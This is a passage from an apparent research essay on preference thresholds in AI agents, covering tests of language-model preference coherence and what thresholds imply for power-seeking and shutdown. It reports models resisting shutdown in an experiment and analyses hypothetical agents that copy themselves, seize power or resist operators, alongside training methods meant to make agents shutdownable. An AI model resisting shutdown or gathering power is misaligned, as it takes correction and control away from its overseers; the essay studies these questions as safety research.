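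Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this conclusion with statements from the same study. They turned each of 100 statements into a seven-step ladder by adding three progressively worse and three progressively better variations. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The models then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, answering each question 20 times. A consistent model should never choose a higher step less often than a lower one against the same outside statement. On average, models met this standard for about 60% of the combinations of ladder and outside statement. The lowest score was 10%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, where it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

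Larger models weren't always more consistent. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. Reasoning raised those scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of another version of GLM-4.5 from 80% to 71%. Tak and colleagues found a more uniform benefit, with reasoning models in several families complying with the axioms more often.

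In one of their experiments, Qwen3, a small model, chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. With reasoning, it switched sharply from one to the other when their expected values were equal. The smallest difference in expected value tested was about 5%, so any threshold the model has for simple sums of money is probably small, perhaps because it can calculate the expected values. The result is weak evidence about choices it can't reduce to arithmetic.

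The ladders, each a series of graded sourings, are closer to such choices. The models nearly always detected a souring when they compared two versions of the same statement, but often failed to respond to it consistently when they compared either version with something else. The booking program from earlier sections shows the same pattern, since it detects a one-dollar charge on a trip but not a $50 difference between two cities. Ajayi and colleagues conclude instead that the models' values are incoherent. They point out that the models answered decisively, choosing the same option nearly every time, and that the failures can't be uniform noise because they were concentrated in topics such as religion and personal freedom.

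But decisive answers don't rule out indifference, because a model might settle every tie by a rule such as choosing the shorter statement. If an outside statement is within one threshold of both the fourth and fifth steps of a ladder, the model could choose the fourth step over that statement, and that statement over the fifth step, without going against any strict preference. The forced choices can't show how many of the failures are of this kind.

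### What does the cost-efficiency index measure?

Economists also test consistency by giving someone a budget and a list of prices, recording which basket of goods the person buys, and repeating this with different prices. If the person buys basket X when they could have afforded Y, they reveal that they like X at least as much as Y, and if Y was cheaper, that they prefer X. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that some utility function explains all the choices exactly when these revealed preferences never contradict each other.

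The critical cost-efficiency index measures how far budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Suppose someone spends $100 on basket X when basket Y would have cost $98. The next week, prices change, and they spend $100 on Y when X would have cost $97. Each choice seems to show a preference for the chosen basket, so the two choices contradict each other. But if we shrink both budgets to just under 98%, Y is no longer affordable in the first week, so the first choice no longer shows that X is better. The index for these two choices is 0.98, and it would be 1 if no shrinking were needed.

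Paweł Dziewulski proved in 2020 that the index can also be read as a just-noticeable difference. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes this interpretation as based on a consumer's inability to distinguish similar baskets. Someone who can't tell a basket from one up to 2% smaller might produce an index of 0.98.

Yiting Chen and colleagues made the first well-known use of the index on a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four kinds of decision, involving risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. On Dziewulski's reading, a just-noticeable difference of less than 0.3% of the budget could explain, on average, the model's inconsistencies.

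The index gives only the smallest threshold that could explain the choices, so GPT-3.5's real threshold could be much larger. An agent that ignored differences of up to 10% of its budget would still score a perfect 1 if it settled every tie in line with a single utility function. Andrews also notes that the experiments had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gives a model fewer opportunities to make inconsistent choices than a richer test would.

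Andrews also warns that the index can equal 1 even when choices are contradictory, if one basket costs exactly as much as the budget at which the agent chose another. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, because exact ties then have zero probability. He also cites Federico Echenique's criticisms of how economists interpret the index, and choosing prices at random doesn't address those. An alternative is to measure how much money an exploiter could extract from the choices. This measure is positive whenever there is a contradiction, but it can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys, which makes it awkward for training.

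Andrews wants to use such measures for training as well as testing. A developer could generate budgets automatically, have the model divide them among goods, and penalize it by 1 minus the index. This requires no human judgments about which choices are good. The developer could also word each problem in several ways and penalize the model if a change of wording makes its choices inconsistent. Andrews warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals. Such training also wouldn't necessarily make a model better at telling options apart, because the model could avoid the penalty by breaking ties consistently.

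### Noise or a threshold?

Suppose a tester asks the coffee agent each question many times. The table shows how often the agent chooses the cup with more sugar if it has random error (with equal noise, as in the earlier example) and if it instead has a fixed threshold of 1.

| Choice | Random error | Threshold, flips a coin when indifferent | Threshold, takes the first cup when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
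| Two lumps over one | 66% | 50% | 0% or 100%, depending on the order |
| Three lumps over two | 66% | 50% | 0% or 100%, depending on the order |
| Three lumps over one | 79% | 100% | 100% |

If the tester averages over both orders, the last two columns become identical. A frequency close to 50% could then mean either that the agent is indifferent to a difference it could have responded to or that the options are almost exactly tied.

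A tester could distinguish random error from a threshold by offering choices with many small differences in utility. Under random error, even a slight advantage makes an option somewhat more likely to be chosen, whereas an agent that flips a coin below a threshold chooses it 50% of the time until the advantage exceeds the threshold, and 100% of the time after that. For the noisy coffee agent, an advantage of 0.1 raises the frequency only from 50% to about 52.7%, so a tester would need about 2,700 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When a model's internal scores are available, the tester can read the probability directly from them.

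Reading these scores also shows where some of the noise comes from. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. Buchanan and Foster show that this is exactly a random-utility model, in which the model adds independent errors of the same kind to all the scores and picks the highest total. When the only possible answers are A and B, with scores s(A) and s(B), the probability of A is

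P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If we say that the model prefers an option when it chooses it more than 75% of the time, its threshold is a difference in scores of about 1.1 × T.

After correcting for position, we can use Buchanan and Foster's estimates to express this threshold as a difference in expected return. At a temperature of 1, it is about 0.7 percentage points for Gemma 4 and about 28 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The returns in the experiment ranged from 2% to 18%, so a difference in return alone would never be enough for Llama to show a preference by this standard. But halving the temperature halves these thresholds, and they approach zero as the temperature does. If a model has a threshold for some other reason, such as a rule for ignoring small differences, lowering the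 temperature shouldn't remove it.

The calculation also assumes that a portfolio's score stays the same from one question to the next, apart from the effect of position. This is doubtful, because in the same experiments, adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two often changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives further evidence against a single utility scale with equal noise. The study tested seven models with public weights on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one scale and equal noise, and it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule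 more than noise could explain. In a dilemma about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A constant threshold doesn't explain these results either. If an agent has a threshold and flips a fair coin when indifferent, ranking the options by how often they win recovers the order of their utilities, and the agent never breaks the rule for options in that order. Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model switches between several consistent rankings, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. But to fit the mixture, they pooled answers across wordings and orders. Pooling may make a mixture look more plausible than it is. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, a mixture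 fit only 13 of the 60 separate sets, but it fit four of the five models after the sets were averaged.

### A test that could find a threshold

The continuity test in *Sparks of Rationality* comes close to measuring a preference threshold directly. A model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. The probability rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the model can answer "Indifferent". If it answered "Indifferent" from 40% to 60% and chose an option at every other probability, its threshold would be at least $2 and less than $3 of expected value. Tak and colleagues use the answers to check for a single switch between the options, not to measure the range of indifference. They also tell the model to maximize its money, so it has little reason to ignore a difference it can calculate.

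A better test would ask for the model's own preference, or its choice on behalf of a user, and always allow "no preference" as an answer. The listening tests in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) already give people this option, which helps to separate recordings that sound alike from those on which listeners really disagree.

Language models may not use such an answer reliably. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to select an option that met certain requirements or answer "none of the above". They never gave that answer when an option met them. When none did, GPT-5.2 gave it 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 3%. A model can also consider answering "Indifferent" for irrelevant reasons. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 to choose between $20 and $30, it repeatedly raised that answer in its written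 reasoning, on the grounds that an AI can't receive money, before it settled on $30.

The test therefore needs control questions. Some should offer identical options, so that "no preference" is the right answer, and others should include an obviously better option. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) suggests another control, in which the model chooses for a simulated user who is explicitly indifferent. The tester should present each pair of options in both orders and with several wordings, and count a strict preference only if the model chooses the same option every time.

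The next step is to add graded sourings. Suppose a model chooses between two hotels, and the tester raises the price of one a dollar at a time. If the model has a constant threshold worth $5 and values every dollar equally, an added charge will affect its choice between two offers of the same hotel only when the charge exceeds $5. Between the two different hotels, it will have no preference over a range of prices $10 wide, because the threshold applies in both directions. The range between different hotels should therefore be twice the smallest charge that affects the model's choice when the hotel is the same. If a one-dollar charge affects that choice but the model has no preference between the different hotels over a range of $100, it is like the booking program and open to the Precaution Money Pump.

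The same answers would reveal any patterns that rule out a constant threshold. The tester could look for the two-pairs pattern with two hotels, each at two prices, as in the example of the trips to Austin and Boston. To look for the chain of three plus one, the tester could use three familiar hotels and one the model knows little about, which would play the role of the back road in the navigation example.

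Such a search would require few comparisons but be prone to false alarms. Fifty options require only 1,225 pairwise comparisons, but they form 230,300 groups of four in which the patterns could appear. Identifying a two-pairs pattern takes four comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, at least one will be wrong almost a fifth of the time. The tester should therefore repeat the comparisons behind every apparent pattern with new wordings, and count only the patterns that appear again.

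## What can be predicted about a capable agent with thresholds?

How well we can predict a threshold agent depends on how large its threshold is relative to the stakes and whether it applies the threshold to whole plans or to one act at a time. It also depends on whether the agent keeps its threshold, since the pressure towards coherence that AI Impacts describes may shrink the threshold as the agent becomes more capable.

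### Will capable agents lose their thresholds?

Arbital proposes that this pressure could come from the agent itself or from its makers and training. Grace adds that coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

Suppose an agent with a threshold of 1 faces a series of similar decisions, and in each it picks an option worth 0.4 less than the best one. Each loss is below the threshold, but three of them add up to 1.2, which is above it. If the agent evaluates all three decisions together, it strictly prefers a finer way of choosing that picks the best option each time. If it only compares single acts, it never has a reason to change, however many decisions it faces.

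Grace doubts that an incoherent agent would necessarily want to reform by its own standards. AI Impacts suggests that an agent with circular preferences could instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good. The traveller who paid for three taxis strictly preferred each ride, and those preferences count against the wish to keep the $150. A threshold agent, by contrast, strictly prefers not to lose 1.2 and has no preference for any of the three choices that add up to that loss, so it gives up nothing it wants by reforming.

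The agent may still have to give up some utility to compare options more precisely. If a finer comparison uses up 0.1 per decision, the agent gains a net 0.3 each time and needs four decisions before the total exceeds its threshold. If the comparison uses up 0.3, the agent needs eleven decisions, and at 0.5 it does better to keep its current precision. An agent that flips a coin between two options whose utilities differ by d loses d/2 on average. If finding out which is better uses up c, the effort is worthwhile only when d is greater than 2c. An agent that could set its own threshold would therefore lower it to about 2c and no further. Faster computers reduce c but don't bring it to zero.

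Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues more broadly that perfect coherence isn't worth the effort. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and is able to. Removing it also gives limited protection, because fraud, threats and better information work against expected utility maximizers too. The effort spent on coherence could instead have made the system better at something else, such as finance. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. He expects optimization to push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations they meet often, but not to make them perfectly coherent.

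One drawback on Bales's list doesn't apply to thresholds. When an AI with circular preferences builds a successor without them, the successor has to lack one of the original's strict preferences, so it may give up resources for what the original considers a change for the worse. A successor with the same utilities and a smaller threshold keeps every strict preference of the original and adds new ones. This makes a threshold easier to give up than circular preferences. But an agent has less to gain by giving up a constant threshold because, unlike circular preferences, it doesn't expose the agent to a forcing money pump.

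Training can push an agent to notice smaller differences even when the agent compares only single acts and so has no reason of its own to change. An agent that forgoes 0.4 in each of a thousand decisions scores 400 less than one that doesn't, and a training process that rewards the total will favor the second agent. Competition between companies has a similar effect. But if the total also counts the computing used, both training and competition can favor an agent that ignores small differences over a more precise one that uses more computing. Training also doesn't push an agent to notice differences that don't affect the reward. If a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, the grading gives a programmer no reason to notice that one passing version runs slightly faster.

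Training may also hide a threshold without removing it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) notes that the standard training environments for AI agents always have an optimal policy that never chooses at random. An agent trained to perfection in such an environment may pick the same option every time, even when another is equally good. Similarly, an agent with a threshold could learn to always take the first of two routes that differ by less than the threshold, and its choices would look like a firm preference.

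Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made humans coherent, but adds that well-designed computers have matched some products of evolution in much less time. Current language models still sometimes make circular choices, as shown by the tests in the previous section. It seems reasonable to expect capable agents to have small thresholds where they make many similar decisions with a lot at stake, and larger ones elsewhere.

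### Which predictions survive a threshold?

Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. Writers on AI safety call these instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them as means to whatever else it wants. Suppose an agent compares whole plans with a threshold of 1 in expected utility. If avoiding shutdown would raise its expected utility by 5, it prefers to avoid shutdown, as an exact maximizer would. If the gain would be only 0.8, it has no preference and may or may not resist.

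The chance of success matters as well as the size of the gain. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes Thornley's theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, including transitive preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to get by staying on will reliably try to prevent the press. A threshold agent violates transitivity, so the conclusion may not hold for it. If staying on is worth 5 more than shutdown, and interference lowers the chance of a press by 15 percentage points, the expected gain from interfering is 0.75, which is below the agent's threshold of 1. The agent prefers to interfere only if it can lower the chance by more than 20 points. An exact maximizer would interfere for any reduction, provided interfering had no downside.

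Existing tests of shutdown resistance don't vary the stakes in this way. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through a list of math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72%. Thorstad objects that this was a single task in which resistance did no significant harm. A more useful test for thresholds would vary the number of problems remaining, to see whether a model that resists shutdown with fifty left also resists with one.

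*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) proves that expected utility maximizers tend to prefer more power, which includes resources and influence. Tarsney identifies an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can bring about. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he gives it a random utility function between 0 and 1, chosen so that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favorite. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because whatever the agent wants, it can take the best lottery from the smaller set and shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

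The second result no longer holds for an agent with a threshold, because that small shift may be worth only 0.001, too little for the agent to prefer the larger set. But the agent still never prefers the smaller set, since the best lottery in the larger one is at least as good. So a threshold can make an agent indifferent to gaining power, but it can't make the agent prefer less power.

Tarsney also shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the results are more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A threshold also makes the least difference in these cases. An agent with absolute power can bring about its favorite outcome, which has a utility of 1. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore prefer guaranteed absolute power to its present prospects unless those were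 already worth 0.9 or more. Suppose its prospects are worth 0.5, and a failed attempt to seize power would leave it with 0. An exact maximizer would try if the chance of success were above 50%, and the threshold agent would prefer to try if the chance were above 60%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results like these don't support the most serious warnings about AI. He separates three claims:

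- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have several goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is much stronger than the second, and he finds no good argument for it.

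A threshold also separates the first claim from the second, since a resource can help an agent slightly without the agent preferring to acquire it. But a threshold doesn't restrain the agent as Thorstad's scruples would. Suppose two plans are identical except that one slightly harms a bystander, and this harm lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, less than the threshold. The agent then has no preference for the harmless plan. The threshold also gives no protection when the agent has much to gain, as in the third claim.

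If the threshold is larger than the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, the agent has no strict preferences, so we cannot predict what it will do from its utility function.

### What happens if the threshold applies at every step?

An agent that never compares whole plans is harder to predict. Suppose an agent can copy itself to ten servers, one each day, and each copy lowers its chance of a loss worth 5 by ten percentage points, so each copy is worth 0.5. If the agent compares whole plans, it prefers making ten copies to making none, and every plan it finds acceptable includes at least eight. If it applies its threshold to each day's choice separately, it has no preference about any of the copies, and it could end up with none or with all ten. Its operators couldn't rely on this indifference to keep it from gaining power gradually, because an indifferent agent could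 still make each copy.

We can still put an upper bound on how much such an agent loses overall. Suppose it receives a reward at each step, and a reward n steps from now counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Let L be the most that the agent's total discounted reward can fall short of the best possible total, across all starting situations.

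1. At the current step, the agent picks an action whose total value, if it chose perfectly afterwards, is at most δ below the best. So it loses at most δ through this choice.
2. From the next step on, it loses at most L. Because that loss is one step away, it counts as at most γL now.
3. The total loss is therefore at most δ + γL. Since this is true in every situation, it is true in the worst one, so L ≤ δ + γL.

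Solving for L gives

L ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

With a threshold of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can be as large as 100. The same bound holds if the agent correctly predicts its own later mistakes instead of assuming that it will choose perfectly. For example, an agent might be offered a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 at every step. The difference never exceeds its threshold, so it may take 0 forever and lose 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100.

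In that example the agent loses everything it could have had. More generally, if the reward at each step is between 0 and R, the total is between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so the greatest possible loss is δ/R of that range, whatever the discount factor. With a threshold of 1, the agent could lose the entire range when R is 1, but at most 1% of it when R is 100.

Patience, meaning a high discount factor, matters in arguments about shutdown. Thorstad describes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut itself down. They take any reward function that favors shutdown there and swap two of its rewards, which yields a function that favors staying active if the discount factor is high enough. They conclude that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds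 this assumption of equal likelihood implausible because modern systems apply what they learn in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones.

For a patient agent, a threshold at every step affects ordinary work far more than it affects shutdown. Suppose the agent has a threshold of 1 and expects a reward of 0.5 at each future step. With a discount factor of 0.99, shutdown would reduce its expected discounted reward by about 50, so it strictly prefers any single act that would certainly prevent shutdown. It may still ignore differences of up to 1 in how well it does its job, so it could perform badly and yet resist its operators.

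### Does coherence predict goals at all?

All these predictions assume that we know something about the agent's utilities. Shah objected that some utility function fits any behavior, even that of a robot that twitches on the floor. Bales agrees that learning only that an AI maximizes expected utility would tell us nothing about what it will do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

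In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers two definitions of coherent behavior over time. If an agent's preferences are about whole histories of the world, the traveller with the three taxis may simply like round trips, and no series of choices can be incoherent. If they are about the state of the world at each moment, the round trip looks like a waste, but so do some ordinary goals. For example, a writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment can't settle whether she has succeeded. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

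A threshold partly answers the point that an agent never returns to the same state. If a few extra memories matter less to the traveller than the threshold, the traveller treats the two visits to Berkeley as equivalent, which gives an observer a reason to do the same. But an agent may care a great deal about a memory. Small differences can also add up over many trips, so the first visit and the hundredth may not be equivalent even if each visit is equivalent to the next.

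Grace replies to Shah that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that the agent's internal preferences matter, not just what an observer could read into its actions. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks these purchases highest. But if the assistant actually wants only for its user to have money and a gym membership, preferably a better one, and it weighs these aims inconsistently, it is wasting the user's money. Both the assistant and its makers then have a reason to correct the weights. The corrected assistant will probably still care about gyms and money.

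Thresholds support Grace's view that reform makes agents more goal-directed. If an agent with a threshold of 1 flips a coin between options whose utilities differ by 0.6, it picks the worse one half the time. Reducing the threshold to 0.1 stops this without changing the agent's utilities, so it pursues the same goal more steadily.

In another respect, thresholds make Shah's objection stronger. Bales would answer the objection by finding out which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, perhaps by studying current training methods or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple ones. If we know the utilities and beliefs of an exact maximizer, we can predict everything it does except how it breaks ties. For a threshold agent, we also need to know something about the size of its threshold. If the threshold could be any size, knowing the agent's utility function completely doesn't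 rule out any behavior, since a large enough threshold makes the agent indifferent between all its options.

Knowing an upper limit on the threshold restores most of the lost predictive power. If we know that the threshold is at most 1, we can predict every choice between two options whose expected utilities differ by more than 1. Finding such a limit may be easier than discovering an AI's goals, but a limit for one kind of comparison may not hold for another, as the booking program shows.

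Bales suggests that the content of an AI's goals may matter more than whether it fits a particular formula. He imagines a system whose utility is the number of chess games it wins, with no limit on when or where. A goal this broad could give the system reasons to survive and acquire resources, and it would make most thresholds unimportant. Even if the system ignored any difference of up to a hundred games, it would strongly prefer to survive if that meant winning millions more. With the same threshold, a system concerned only with winning tonight's ten games would have no preferences, because no two outcomes could differ by more than ten games.

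### Can a threshold keep an agent shutdownable?

A threshold can make an agent indifferent to its own shutdown, which might make it seem useful for safety. Thornley's related proposal instead uses incomplete preferences, and it begins with a problem for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. In *The shutdown problem*, an earlier version of the proposal, Thornley considers three trajectories, or possible lives of the agent. One is short because it ends early, and the other two are long, with the agent preferring one to the other. If the agent is exactly indifferent between the short trajectory and the worse long one, it must prefer the better long one to the short one. It can therefore lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones. Thornley calls this a knife edge, because the agent may resist shutdown if that long trajectory becomes slightly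 better, or seek shutdown if it becomes slightly worse.

An agent with a threshold is indifferent over a range of values, not only when two trajectories are worth exactly the same. If the short trajectory is worth 3 to an agent with a threshold of 1, the agent has no preference between it and any long trajectory worth between 2 and 4. But the agent prefers a long trajectory worth 8, because that is outside the range.

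Thornley wants an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates as POST. Such an agent may prefer five paperclips to four when both lives are short or both are long, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however much either is improved. Thornley contrasts this lack of preference with his own between pistachio and mint ice cream, which would disappear if someone put raisins in the mint.

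No threshold can produce this pattern, even one that varies from option to option. Suppose an agent prefers one short trajectory to another and one long trajectory to another. If its preferences form an interval order, the two-pairs condition requires it to prefer either the better short trajectory to the worse long one or the better long trajectory to the worse short one. Either preference is between trajectories of different lengths. Raising the threshold until such preferences disappear would also remove all preferences among the short trajectories or all preferences among the long ones. In Koida's terms, Thornley's proposal needs a threshold that is infinite between trajectories of different lengths and finite between trajectories of the same length.

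A numerical example from Thornley's paper shows what the proposal is meant to achieve. An agent that makes paperclips can either let its operators shut it down or try to resist. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to live longer.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
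| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. An agent with a threshold of one paperclip has no preference, because resisting yields only 0.6 more paperclips in expectation, so it might or might not resist. If all the paperclip quantities were ten times as large, the difference would be 6 and this agent would prefer to resist.

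Thornley's agent allows shutdown in both cases. For any given lifespan, it makes more paperclips if it allowed shutdown, and it doesn't care how long it lives. Thornley derives this behavior from POST and the principle that an agent with no preference among several results won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if you like all the flavors on an ice-cream wheel equally, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

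This argument requires the agent to notice what it loses by resisting shutdown. If it ignored differences of up to one paperclip between lives of the same length, it would have no preference between allowing and resisting shutdown in the original example, and might do either. Thornley's proposal therefore works best for an agent that has no preference between lives of different lengths but discriminates finely between lives of the same length. Such an agent shows the same two-pairs pattern as the person with the apple and the orange, and the Precaution Money Pump exploits that pattern. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, which he thinks an engineer can train into an agent whether or not choosing that way is rational.

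In *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a training method for the proposal. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by presenting the same choice 32 times and reducing the reward whenever a model kept choosing options of the same length. Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer option fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and after training it almost always picked the best option of whichever length it chose.

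They then tried the models on new problems in which delaying shutdown required a sacrifice, as in the paperclip example. Training lowered the average probability of making that sacrifice from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of problems in which making it was the most likely choice fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. This is a large improvement, but under Thornley's theory the probability should be zero. Perhaps the models' choices reflected the sacrifice only some of the time, as those of an agent with random error would. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so required no sacrifice.

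The proposal can make an agent forgo large gains. Thorstad describes a game in which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An agent trained by this method presses the button about half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins, so there is no limit to how much it can forgo. A threshold agent would press the button whenever the extra coins were worth more than its threshold. This sensitivity to large gains makes it useful in the game but unsafe near a shutdown button. Thorstad doubts that the forgone gains are justified without better evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

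Another approach is to make obedience matter more than any amount of other value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown in a game where an AI assists a human. Each act combines a choice about whether to shut down with a choice about what else to do, and preferences about one must not depend on preferences about the other. With non-Archimedean utilities, some differences are infinitely larger than others, so no number of paperclips could outweigh a shutdown instruction. Such preferences violate the Continuity axiom, but Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump that forces a sure loss on an agent for violating it. The closest result is that the agent may pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. A bounded agent would struggle to do this consistently because some of those risks would be too small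 for it to detect.
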